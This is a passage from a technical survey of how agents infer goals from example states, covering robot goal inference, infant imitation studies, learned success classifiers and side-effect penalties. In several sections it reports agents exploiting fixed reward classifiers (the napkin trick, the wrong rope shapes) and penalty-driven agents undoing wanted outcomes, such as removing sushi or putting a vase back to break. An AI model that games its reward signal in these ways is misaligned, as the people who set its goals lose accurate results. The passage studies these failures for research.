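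The 65 centimetres count equally against both explanations, so they cancel out. When the box ends up where both conditions hold, the formula favours the condition that was harder to reach from the box's starting position. For this comparison, the video supplies that starting position, the fact that the bowl moved afterwards, and the bowl's route. A photograph of the finished kitchen shows none of these, and a second one taken before the work began would add only the first.

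Huang and colleagues tested the system on 24 cooking tasks in a mock-up kitchen. In each task, a person pours tomato soup or spam into a bowl and cooks it on the stove, but a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocks one of the two steps. In half of the tasks, putting the blocking object in its new place is also part of the goal. The researchers recorded four videos of each task, 96 in all, and left out those with large gaps in the tracking. An answer counted as a success only if it matched the true goal exactly.

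| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 for the blocking object | Exact goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All facts true in the last frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0% |
| All facts the actions achieved | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 17% |
| Statistics on the start and end of each segment | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 26% |
| Movement costs without "out of the way" | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 29% |
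| Full method | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 47% |

The final state alone never gave the exact goal. It contained nearly all of the goal's facts, but about two thirds of the facts in it were not part of the goal. The full method found the exact goal 21 percentage points more often than the best rival method, and 18 points more often than the version that ignored whether objects were in the way.

Most of the improvement from the first row to the second probably comes from leaving out facts that were true from the start, which would also be possible with a photograph of the starting kitchen. For the blocking objects, a list of what the actions achieved had an F1 of 0.57, hardly better than the final state's 0.53. Watching therefore helped with by-products only when the system also considered why someone might have moved the object. Even then, the system got more than half of the goals at least partly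 wrong.

In a separate demonstration, a robot in a real kitchen used a goal inferred from one of the videos. The person in the video had moved the sugar box, but for the robot the box was already out of the way, so it left the box alone and cooked the spam.

### Infants who see only the result

In the developmental psychology study *Re-enacting intended acts*, Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) found that infants of 12 and 18 months reproduced an action more often after seeing the whole action and its result than after seeing only the result. In the result-only condition, for example, infants saw a toy dumbbell only in two halves, so they had no start state to compare it with.

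Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, showed some infants the start state as well as the end state. These infants looked at a toy for ten seconds, a screen hid it while the experimenter worked on it, and then they looked at the result for ten seconds. Other infants saw the full action or a failed attempt. There were five toys and ten infants in each condition. The table shows the percentage of trials in which infants produced the intended result.

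| What the infants saw | 19 months, first action | 19 months, within 20 seconds | 17 months, first action | 17 months, within 20 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full demonstration | 60 | 76 | 62 | 70 |
| Failed attempt | 32 | 54 | 24 | 44 |
| Start and end only | 26 | 48 | 16 | 39 |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 28 | 48 |
| Unrelated handling | 12 | 25 | – | – |

Infants who saw the full demonstration were more than twice as likely to produce the result with their first action as those who saw only the start and end states. The difference was smaller after 20 seconds, and with so few infants it was not statistically significant at 19 months and only borderline at 17 months.

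The experiment measures both whether infants understand that someone wanted a result and whether they can produce it. Infants who had seen only the start and end more often began by touching a different part of the toy than the experimenter had, and some then found their own method. One toy had a buzzer that the experimenter pressed with a stick, and a few of these infants pressed it with a finger instead. The demonstration therefore taught infants, in part, how to produce the result. A robot with a good planner could work out a method itself, so seeing only results would probably hinder it less than it did the infants.

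Behaviour can also reveal a goal that nobody reached, which a photograph of a success can't do. In a 1995 experiment, Andrew Meltzoff found that 18-month-olds produced the intended result as often after watching failed attempts as after watching successful ones. He concluded that they had understood what the adult was trying to do. Huang, Heyes and Charman question this conclusion because infants did just as well when the experimenter only held the relevant parts close together. The infants may just have noticed how the parts fit.

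In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) gave 48 children aged about two and a half a plastic tube that opened either at the ends or in the middle. Some saw a full demonstration, some saw an adult try and fail to open it, some found tubes that were already open, and some saw nothing beforehand. Children opened the tube more often if they had watched an adult handle it, even if the adult had failed to open it. Of the 15 who then used one of the two demonstrated actions, bending or twisting, 14 used the one they had seen.

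The same study tested 50 chimpanzees, with other chimpanzees as demonstrators. The observers opened the tube about equally often in every condition. Those that had found an open tube tended to open theirs in the same place, while those that had watched a failed attempt tended to try the other place. Of the ten that succeeded after a full demonstration, only two used the demonstrator's action. The chimpanzees learned roughly what a photograph would have shown them, which was enough to open the tube.

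A photograph of the end state isn't enough when the behaviour is itself the goal. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, the infants usually just put it in the house. When there was no house, they copied the hopping and the sounds. An agent that saw only a photograph of the mouse on the mat would probably conclude that the adult wanted the mouse there.

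### When behaviour misleads

People's actions also depend on their circumstances, which the agent may not share. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), an adult made a toy dog enter a house by jumping down the chimney. The infants then had a turn, always with the door open. The chimney was used at least once by 13 of the 16 infants who had seen the demonstration with the door open, but by only 7 of the 16 who had seen it with the door locked. The difference appeared mainly in the second of two trials. Schwier and colleagues conclude that even one-year-olds understand that a constraint can explain an unusual action.

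In a 2002 study, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead. A week later, 69 per cent used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, compared with 21 per cent if she had been holding a blanket around herself. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) replicated this difference, with 71 against 29 per cent. But when infants first had a familiarisation phase, 73 per cent copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied. This suggests that the blanket had distracted infants in the original study, and that they may not have been reasoning about the adult's choice.

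A photograph of the lit lamp doesn't show whether someone used a hand or a forehead, so the agent can switch it on in whatever way suits its own body. This also keeps it from copying inefficient methods. Carpenter and Call's *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds copied how an adult held a rake even when this made it harder to pull in a toy, whereas apes ignored the adult's technique.

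Photographs leave out the noise in how people worked, but they still include accidental results. If someone knocked the lamp switch with an elbow while carrying plates, the photograph shows the lamp on, just as it would if they had wanted light. A video might show the accident. Carpenter and Call also describe a study in which infants aged 14 to 18 months saw an adult perform two similar actions, saying "There!" after one and "Woops!" after the other. The infants more often copied the actions followed by "There!"

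The cracker-box method depends on a careful demonstrator for the same reason. Huang and colleagues assume that the person is trying to make the goal clear. If someone only wants the box out of the way but slides it too far, into storage, the result counts in the formula as evidence that they meant to store it.

### Inferring intent from one to three demonstrations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning without a fixed list of candidate goals. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives one to three demonstrations and generates possible explanations as short Python programs. Each program turns a description of a scene into goals, ordered steps and constraints for a planner. The planner scores how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would have been if that explanation were true, and the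 model uses the scores to generate better programs.

The scoring compares what the demonstrator did with other plans for the same goal, so a detour counts as evidence of an intended stop only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better. Explanations also score higher when they account for something unlikely. If only one in twenty of the easy ways of putting a mug on a coaster would happen to keep it upright throughout, then seeing it stay upright favours, by 20 to 1, an explanation that requires this over one that doesn't. This is much like the size principle, applied to movements instead of states.

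Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on a simulated tabletop with coloured shapes, where a typical task was to put the largest triangle in the top right corner and all the others in the bottom left. They compared it with the same kind of model without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene.

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
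| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks with added logic, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

When the system had the scores, two more demonstrations almost doubled its success rate on spatial tasks, presumably because it could rule out explanations that fit one demonstration but not the others. The extra demonstrations hardly helped without the scores.

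Zandonati and colleagues then tested four sorting and tidying tasks on a real robot arm, with demonstrations lasting two to four minutes. The system recovered the intent in 75 per cent of trials, that is, for three of the four tasks. Planning with the inferred programs in new scenes succeeded 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time after three demonstrations, and the model never recovered the intent. The model did somewhat better when it received less information about the scene, which they attribute to overfitting.

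Some of the remaining failures came after the system had inferred the task correctly. The planner could not always find a way through a cluttered new scene, and the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects. These problems would equally affect a robot that learned from photographs.

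## Success detectors trained on examples

An agent can also learn from the photographs without a list of candidate goals or a model of how someone laid the table. It trains a success detector, a classifier that gives the probability that the task is complete in a given state, and then looks for states with high scores. It usually finds them through reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward.

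A detector can represent goals that a single conjunction can't. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a robot arm to put a book into either of two gaps on a shelf. The success examples covered both gaps, and the robot usually chose the one nearer to where it started. Similarly, a detector in the kitchen could accept either a fork or a spoon. But if any set of states can be the goal, photographs of two states give no information about whether the other 62 are also goals. How a detector classifies a new room therefore depends on how its neural network generalises and on which failures were in its training data.

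### The basic loop and how it fails

Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a lecture on reinforcement learning, sets out the basic method:

1. Collect examples of successful and unsuccessful states.
2. Train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Run reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

The third step causes trouble because the agent searches for high scores, including those the classifier gives by mistake. If all the unsuccessful examples show a bare table, the classifier might accept any table with something white on it. The agent could then get full reward by dropping a napkin on the table.

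Even rare mistakes by the classifier matter, because the agent tries so many states. Singh and colleagues trained a robot for 25,000 steps to drape a cloth over a box. Over that many steps, a classifier that wrongly accepted one failure in a thousand would accept about 25, and the robot would learn to return to them. In their experiments, a robot trained with a fixed classifier failed all ten trials on each of three tasks, even though the classifier had 80 success images per task.

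### Adding the agent's own states as negatives

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) keep training the classifier while the agent learns. In each round, the agent acts, and the classifier then learns to separate the success examples from the states the agent just visited. If the agent discovers the napkin trick, tables with napkins become negative examples and the trick stops working.

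VICE's classifier has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

where p(s, a) is a learned score for success and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The original version needs an action with every success example, which a photograph doesn't provide. Singh and colleagues later filled the gap with actions drawn from the current policy.

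Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. They compared it with a fixed classifier, whose negative examples came from random behaviour, and with an agent rewarded only when it was actually in the goal area. The last three columns show the average final distance from the goal, so lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
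| Move a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a spot on four legs | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder to a target | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, and with the fixed classifier it ended up further away on average. VICE did better than the true success signal on two tasks, because its scores rise as the agent approaches the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the agent arrives.

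These tasks used far more examples than most principals would supply. With 80 examples on the real robot, VICE draped the cloth in every trial and shelved the book in 60 per cent of trials, but never pushed a mug onto a coaster. When the robot could also ask the user to label 25 to 75 images during training, it succeeded in every trial of all three tasks.

### When the agent really succeeds

Once the agent can lay the table properly, VICE's negative examples include properly laid tables. Suppose the classifier learns from the three photographs and 3,000 of the agent's own states, half of which show a laid table. A laid table is then labelled as a success 3 times and as a failure 1,500 times, so its score falls to about 0.002.

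Stanford's remedy is to train on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The ideal classifier's output for a state is then

D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s))

where p₊(s) is the state's share of the positives and p₋(s) its share of the negatives. Laid tables make up all of the positives and half of the negatives, so they score 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The lecture concludes that successful states will always score at least 0.5.

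This holds for successful states as a group, but not for each one. The lamp is off in a third of the photographs. If the agent always leaves it off, and half of the negatives show a laid table with the lamp off, that state scores (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. A laid table with the lamp on scores 1, because it never appears among the negatives. The agent therefore gets more reward for switching the lamp on, although the principal accepts the room either way. If it then always leaves the lamp on, the score for the lamp-on state starts to fall instead. According to the lecture, this kind of training can be unstable.

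Training a success detector can still be worthwhile. In one robot experiment described in the lecture, a policy that directly imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning with a classifier trained on the final states of those demonstrations reached 62 per cent, although the agent could also learn from the full demonstrations.

### What a detector can learn from earlier tasks

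With only a handful of photographs, a detector needs some other source of information about which features matter. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, get it from earlier tasks. Their method uses meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. It looks for starting parameters θ from which a small adjustment is enough:

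θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ, D⁺)

D⁺ is a small set of success examples from one task, L measures the classifier's error on them, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The program then tests the adjusted classifier on other successes and failures from the same task, and changes θ to reduce the errors. After the program has trained on many tasks, it can adapt the classifier to a new task with five success examples and no failures.

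For arranging objects, Xie and colleagues used 122 earlier tasks with about 25 positive and 45 negative images each. A typical goal was to have a fork to the right of a plate. The robot's arm was in a random position in every image, so the classifier could learn that the relative positions of objects matter and the position of the arm doesn't. This learned knowledge is much like the prior the planner needed for the window and the vase, and it has the same weakness. If no earlier task had a goal about windows, the classifier would probably ignore the window even for a principal who wants it closed.

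In a simulated navigation test, an agent using this method found the right object in 77.8 per cent of 45 trials. Agents rewarded for matching the example images found it in 33 or 44 per cent, depending on how the program measured similarity. In a task of arranging a simulated rope into a given shape, the method's median error was 0.27, compared with 0.54 for matching pixels and 0.16 for a reward based on the rope's true shape.

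The classifier stays fixed while the agent learns a new task, so the agent can still exploit it. To limit this, Xie and colleagues give no reward for scores below a threshold, which they choose using a separate set of tasks. Even so, in most of the rope tasks that went badly, the agent earned high scores for the wrong shape.

### Recursive Classification of Examples

All these detectors judge the current state. Eysenbach and colleagues' Recursive Classification of Examples (RCE) instead trains a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success later, so there is no separate reward to learn. RCE aims to maximise the probability that the task is complete at a randomly chosen future step, where the chance of choosing the step Δ steps ahead is (1 − γ)γ^Δ. This gives more weight to success that comes soon. The experiments used γ = 0.99.

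The classifier's output C(s, a) converts to this probability as C / (1 − C). The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take some success examples, pair each with an action from the current policy, and train the classifier towards 1 on them, with a weight of 1 − γ.
2. Take a recorded step from a state *s* to a next state *s′*, and calculate *w* = C / (1 − C) for *s′* and the action the policy would take there.
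3. Train the classifier towards γw / (1 + γw) for *s* and the recorded action, with a weight of 1 + γw.
4. Change the policy to favour actions with higher scores.

If *w* is 0.5, the target in the third step is 0.495 / 1.495, or about 0.33, which converts back to a probability of 0.495. Predictions of success therefore spread backwards from the examples and shrink by 1 per cent at each step. When a table lacks only the fork, fetching it gets a high score, even though no photograph shows a table in that condition.

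Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this procedure converges when there are few enough states to list in a table. It is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of (1 − γ) · p(success | s), although the algorithm never calculates that reward.

### Why examples alone don't determine success

RCE treats success in a state as a matter of probability. Two rooms can look the same on all six facts and still differ in something that matters, such as whether the plates are clean. By Bayes' rule,

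p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

The examples only show p(s | success), which is how common each state is among successes. The term p(s) is how often the user was in that state at all, including when the result was unacceptable.

Suppose the principal has two ways of preparing the room, with the lamp on or off, and photographs every success. Two quite different histories could lie behind the same three photographs:

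| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of success | 2 | 1 |
| First history: evenings tried | 4 | 1 |
| First history: success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Second history: evenings tried | 2 | 5 |
| Second history: success rate | 100% | 20% |

The agent should leave the lamp off in the first history and on in the second. More photographs in the same 2:1 ratio wouldn't help distinguish the two histories, because either could produce them.

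Eysenbach and colleagues offer two assumptions that fill the gap. The simpler is that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's recorded experience. They show that VICE depends on a similar, unstated assumption.

The assumption fails when the user and the robot have different abilities. In one example, a person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works with shelves near the floor. Suppose the high shelf appears in 80 per cent of the success examples but only 20 per cent of the robot's record, and the low shelf accounts for the rest of each. The robot would calculate a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for the high shelf and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for the low one, so it would judge the high shelf 16 times as likely to count as success. It would then struggle to reach the high shelf when the low one might have been just as acceptable.

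The other assumption is the worst case, that the user's visits had whatever frequencies make the agent's behaviour look least successful. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the agent's score is then proportional to

(Σ √(π(s) · p(s | success)))²

where π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state *s*. If we count only finished rooms, an agent that always leaves the lamp on scores 2/3 and one that always leaves it off scores 1/3. The best possible score is 1, for leaving it on two thirds of the time, as in the photographs. This protects the agent if some of the examples later turn out to be wrong, but it can also make the agent pursue difficult kinds of success when an easy one would do.

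In practice, RCE behaves somewhat like this if it keeps collecting new experience. In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, an agent trained on a fixed record went straight to the nearer group. An agent that kept adding its recent experience to the record visited both groups, because the score of a success state falls as that state becomes more common in the record. The lamp's score changed under VICE for the same reason.

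### Results with a few hundred examples

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE and several other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each task. RCE did best on all seven and was the only method to make any progress on picking an object out of a bin or hammering in a nail. SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to the example states and 0 to everything else, came closest but made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

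RCE sometimes needed far fewer examples, doing about as well with 20 when pushing a puck and with one when opening a drawer. However, it and every other method failed on versions of the harder tasks that used camera images. The classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so its scores are more useful for comparing actions than for estimating the chance of success.

RCE's lead over SQIL may partly reflect the setup of the comparison. The researchers let RCE pass predictions back ten steps at a time, which substantially improved its results on two of the three tasks where they tested it, but they didn't give SQIL the same feature. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports that SQIL almost always outperformed RCE in its own tests, which included some of the same tasks.

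Ablett and colleagues therefore built their method, VPACE, on SQIL. They added success examples for simple auxiliary tasks such as reaching, grasping and lifting, and had the robot switch between these and the main task as it practised. This gave it more varied experience, but it also led to inflated estimates of how much reward would follow from unfamiliar states. Some estimates were higher than those for the success examples, which can't be right if success is the best possible outcome. One agent learned to grasp two blocks at once instead of stacking them, and another tried to insert the wrong block. VPACE adds a penalty for such estimates:

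λ · E[ max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)² ]

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward, Q_max is the average estimate for the success examples, Q_min is the lowest possible value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for estimates between Q_min and Q_max.

The penalty made a clear difference in the harder block tasks but little in simpler ones. With 50 success examples per task, a real robot learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL alone learned neither. In simulation, halving the usual 200 examples hardly affected the results, but with only 10 the robot was much worse at inserting a block.

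Adding states from full expert demonstrations lowered VPACE's best performance, and RCE also did worse when it learned from them. Both methods treat every state they receive as a success, so a half-finished task earns the same reward as a finished one. A success detector isn't designed to use the extra information in a demonstration.

### Detectors in recent robot systems

Some robot systems from 2026 still use learned success classifiers to determine the reward. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm on four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module into a computer. Each task has its own classifier, trained on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately included near misses among the negatives, such as a module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the classifier's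 score exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

The trained robot succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of trials, even though the classifier was fixed throughout training, as in the 2019 experiments where every trial failed. The near misses probably helped, since they covered many of the mistakes the robot was likely to make. The robot also started close to the right position and learned from 20 demonstrations, and a human operator corrected it when it went wrong, so it had fewer chances to reach states where the classifier was unreliable.

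*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier for only part of the reward. The reward rises as the arrangement of objects gets closer to the final states of demonstration videos, and the robot receives a bonus when the classifier's score passes a threshold chosen separately for each task. The classifier's positive examples come from the last 3 per cent of each video. In a simulated task of putting two shoes in a box, the robot completed the whole task 81.5 per cent of the time with the bonus and never without it. With a bonus based on the simulator's ground-truth success signal instead, the rate was 58 per cent, but the results varied so much between runs that this doesn't show the learned bonus was better.

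Neither paper reports how often its classifier accepts a failed attempt. Johannsmeier and Narang say the near misses reduce these errors, but without a measured rate it is hard to tell how much of the robot's success depends on the near misses or on the threshold of 0.85.

### Features the examples happen to share

The kitchen photographs share more than the facts on the list. All three might have the same camera angle and evening light, and none has a robot arm in it. A detector that works from images can use any of these features to recognise success.

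Under VICE, the effect depends on when the agent practises. If it practises in daylight, the light alone separates its states from the photographs, so the classifier can reject even a perfectly laid table. Practising in the evening avoids this problem because the light matches that in the photographs. The robot's arm causes a similar problem if it appears in all of the agent's images and none of the principal's.

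If the agent never opens the window, it is closed in all the positive and negative examples, so it can't help the classifier tell them apart. If the agent does open it while practising, some negatives will show a laid table with the window open, and no positives will. The classifier may then learn to require a closed window. Whether it does depends on what the agent happened to try, regardless of what the principal wants.

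Varied examples should reduce these problems. In the rope experiment, Xie and colleagues changed the rope's colour and position between examples of the same shape so that the classifier would learn to ignore both. RCE, trained on images of objects of various sizes, learned to reach for objects of sizes it hadn't seen. These results suggest variation helps, but neither study trained the same detector on uniform examples for comparison. The examples also have to vary in the right ways. In the object-arrangement tasks, about a third of the images contained irrelevant objects, yet unfamiliar irrelevant objects were still the most common cause of failure.

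Another approach is to remove incidental features before training. GORDON describes a scene by the types and positions of its objects and leaves out the robot. Protopapa and colleagues tested this by changing the colours in recordings of the shoe task without retraining. They divided the average total reward for successful attempts by that for failed ones. Rewards in this test are negative, so a ratio below 1 means successes scored better. The ratio for a reward learned from raw images rose from 0.90 to 1.76, so failed attempts now scored better. GORDON's ratio stayed at 0.63, but the colour change could hardly have affected it because the simulator supplied the object types and positions directly. On a real robot, a colour change might cause errors in the program that identifies the objects.

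A vision-language model could supply general knowledge about which features matter, for instance that wall colour has nothing to do with whether a table is laid. It can compare an image with a written description of success, so it may need no examples of the task. But the principal would have to write the description, and anything missing from the description would also be missing from the goal. If the model stayed fixed while the agent learned, the agent could also search for images that the model wrongly accepts, as with any other fixed detector.

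## Side effects the examples do not mention

A goal inferred from examples can include only correct conditions and still allow the agent to do damage. Suppose the agent infers the goal "cup, plate and fork on the table". If it lays the table and leaves the window open, it has changed one of the six facts in its description of the kitchen. It can detect that change by comparing the room before and after, but it doesn't know whether the change matters. If it also scratches the table while sliding the plate into place, it can't detect the scratch, because none of the six facts concerns scratches and its description of the kitchen is the same with or without one.

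### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in logic, now known as the frame problem. A rule for what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. A program can't deduce from the rule "moving the cup puts it on the table" that a closed window is still closed. Someone could write a separate rule for every fact an action leaves alone, but *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* puts the number of such rules at about 2 × actions × facts. The kitchen has six facts and 11 actions (moving three items in either direction, opening and closing the window, switching the lamp on and off, and breaking the vase), so it would need about 132 rules.

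STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects, so there is no need to state which facts stay the same. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes a similar proposal in logic, which is to assume as little change as possible. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution to the frame problem assumes completeness, meaning that the rules describe every way a fact can become true or false.

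These solutions predict what will stay the same, but the agent also needs to know what should stay the same. For example, a planner can correctly predict that a window will stay open after the agent opens it and still have no reason to close it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects the two problems, since a designer has to specify both what should change and what should stay the same.

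The scratch shows that the model is incomplete. Because a model can miss such effects, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define side effects as changes in the real world, not in the model. If the model has no fact for an effect, nobody can directly include avoiding it in the goal. They expect models learned from data to have larger vocabularies, which might include scratches. The agent could then detect a scratch, but the person setting the goal might not know that the model has a fact for it. No vocabulary will cover everything, because every model of a complex real setting is incomplete, as Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*.

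Photographs help a little, because a picture of the table may well show the scratch. But an agent that reduces each picture to six facts and deletes the image can't check it later.

### When an inferred goal is misaligned

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a formal account of goals that leave something out. A stated goal G is misaligned with the true goal G\* if at least one sequence of actions π achieves G but not G\*:

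T(π, I, D) ⊇ G, but T(π, I, D) ⊉ G\*

T(π, I, D) is the state that results when the robot carries out π from the start state I, where D is the model of what its actions do. In one example, a user asks for a cup of tea, and the robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good leaves but didn't think to mention it.

The definition also applies to a goal the agent has inferred. Suppose the principal wants the three items on the table and the window closed, but the agent has inferred only that the items should be on the table. Opening the window and then laying the table achieves the inferred goal but not the true one, so the inferred goal is misaligned. It would be aligned for a robot that can't open windows, provided the window was closed to begin with. Whether an inferred goal is aligned therefore depends on what the robot can do and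 the state it starts from.

The most specific goal that fits the photographs is never misaligned in this sense. If the true goal is a conjunction, everything it requires is true in all three photographs, so a plan that achieves all five shared facts also achieves the true goal. However, the definition doesn't cover failures caused by a goal that requires too much. If the window has jammed open, an agent with the five-fact goal has no plan and may leave the table bare, even if the principal doesn't care about the window.

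Mechergui and Sreedharan get a similar upper limit on the true goal from a plan that the user supplies. The user's plan for the tea involves climbing a ladder to reach the good leaves, but this robot can't climb ladders. The true goal must be part of the state the user expects the plan to produce, but that state also includes the ladder's position, so the robot still has to find out which facts matter. The robot may also be unable to reach the expected state. The photographs are more reliable in one respect, because each shows a state that occurred and that the principal accepted.

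The definition is strict, since one bad plan is enough to make a goal misspecified, even if no sensible agent would follow it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's later paper, *Expectation Alignment* (2024), considers rewards instead of goals and requires the bad behaviour to be optimal. It represents the user's expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never visiting a state with a broken vase. A reward that looks right to the user is misspecified if at least one optimal policy for it in the robot's real environment violates an expectation. For example, a reward for laying the table is acceptable in a kitchen where the best plans never disturb anything else, but misspecified if a vase stands on the shortest route from the cupboard. This definition seems closer to what a principal would worry about.

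The later paper also shows that a user's mistaken beliefs about the robot can prevent them from specifying a correct reward. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to the user will then make the robot press the wrong switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should look for the expectations behind the reward, since those stay the same whichever switch is safe.

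A photograph of the safe state would avoid the confusion, because it contains no reference to switches. But photographs of acceptable states don't show what to avoid, and Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may leave out states they believe to be impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. A principal who imagines a robot carrying one plate at a time may not think to protect the vase from a robot that swings a full tray across the room.

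### Counting changed facts

If the agent can't ask which changes are allowed, it can assume that any change nobody requested is probably bad. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe most such methods with one formula:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the specified reward, *b* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far the current state *s* is from *b*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, which is also the idea behind reconstructing the past from an intact vase.

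The simplest measure counts changed facts. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), look for a plan that achieves the goal with as few changes outside it as possible. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, weigh the changes against the cost of the plan by minimising

c(π) + ω · |I △ F|

Here c(π) is the cost of the plan, I △ F is the set of facts that differ between the start state I and the final state F, and ω is the penalty for each change. In the paper's example, a truck can deliver two packages using either of two equally short plans. One leaves the truck in a new place and changes six facts, while the other returns it to where it started and changes four.

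Suppose again that the vase in the kitchen stands on the direct route and that avoiding it adds 2 to the cost. The direct plan costs 3 and changes four facts, including the vase, for a total of 3 + 4ω. The detour costs 5 and changes three facts, for a total of 5 + 3ω. So the agent avoids the vase only if ω is greater than 2. Klassen and colleagues' version leaves out cost, so an agent using it would take the detour however long it was.

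Now suppose the window starts open and blocks the cupboard until the agent closes it. Laying the table then takes four actions and changes four facts. Reopening the window afterwards adds one action and removes one change, so the agent will reopen it if ω is greater than 1. If the principal wanted the window closed, as it is in all three photographs, the penalty makes the agent undo a change the principal wanted, and this happens at any ω large enough to save the vase.

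Measuring changes against the photographs instead of the start state would keep the window closed. But that turns every fact the photographs share into a weak goal, and with ω above 1 the agent would also close windows nobody cares about.

The count also depends on which facts the model uses to describe the world. Moving the truck changes two facts, because the model has a separate fact for each place the truck could be, whereas moving the cup in the six-fact kitchen changes only one. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that counting does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A designer could give the vase more weight than the lamp, but would have to know that the vase matters more.

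### Keeping options open

Breaking a vase is worse than opening a window partly because nobody can reverse it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state *x*, |S| is the number of states, and *s′* is the baseline. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise shrinks by a factor of γ with each step needed. An older approach measures only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

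With γ = 0.99 and one action per change, breaking the kitchen vase gives a penalty of about 0.49, because half of the 64 states become unreachable. Opening the window gives a penalty of about 0.005, because the agent can close it again in one step. This is much more sensible than penalizing both equally as one changed fact.

The choice of baseline determines whether the penalty blocks wanted changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the start state, the person eating the sushi counts as a loss of reachable states, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

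An alternative is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person then eats in both cases, so the agent gets no penalty. But in another environment, where the agent got a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent in the kitchen reopens the window for a similar reason.

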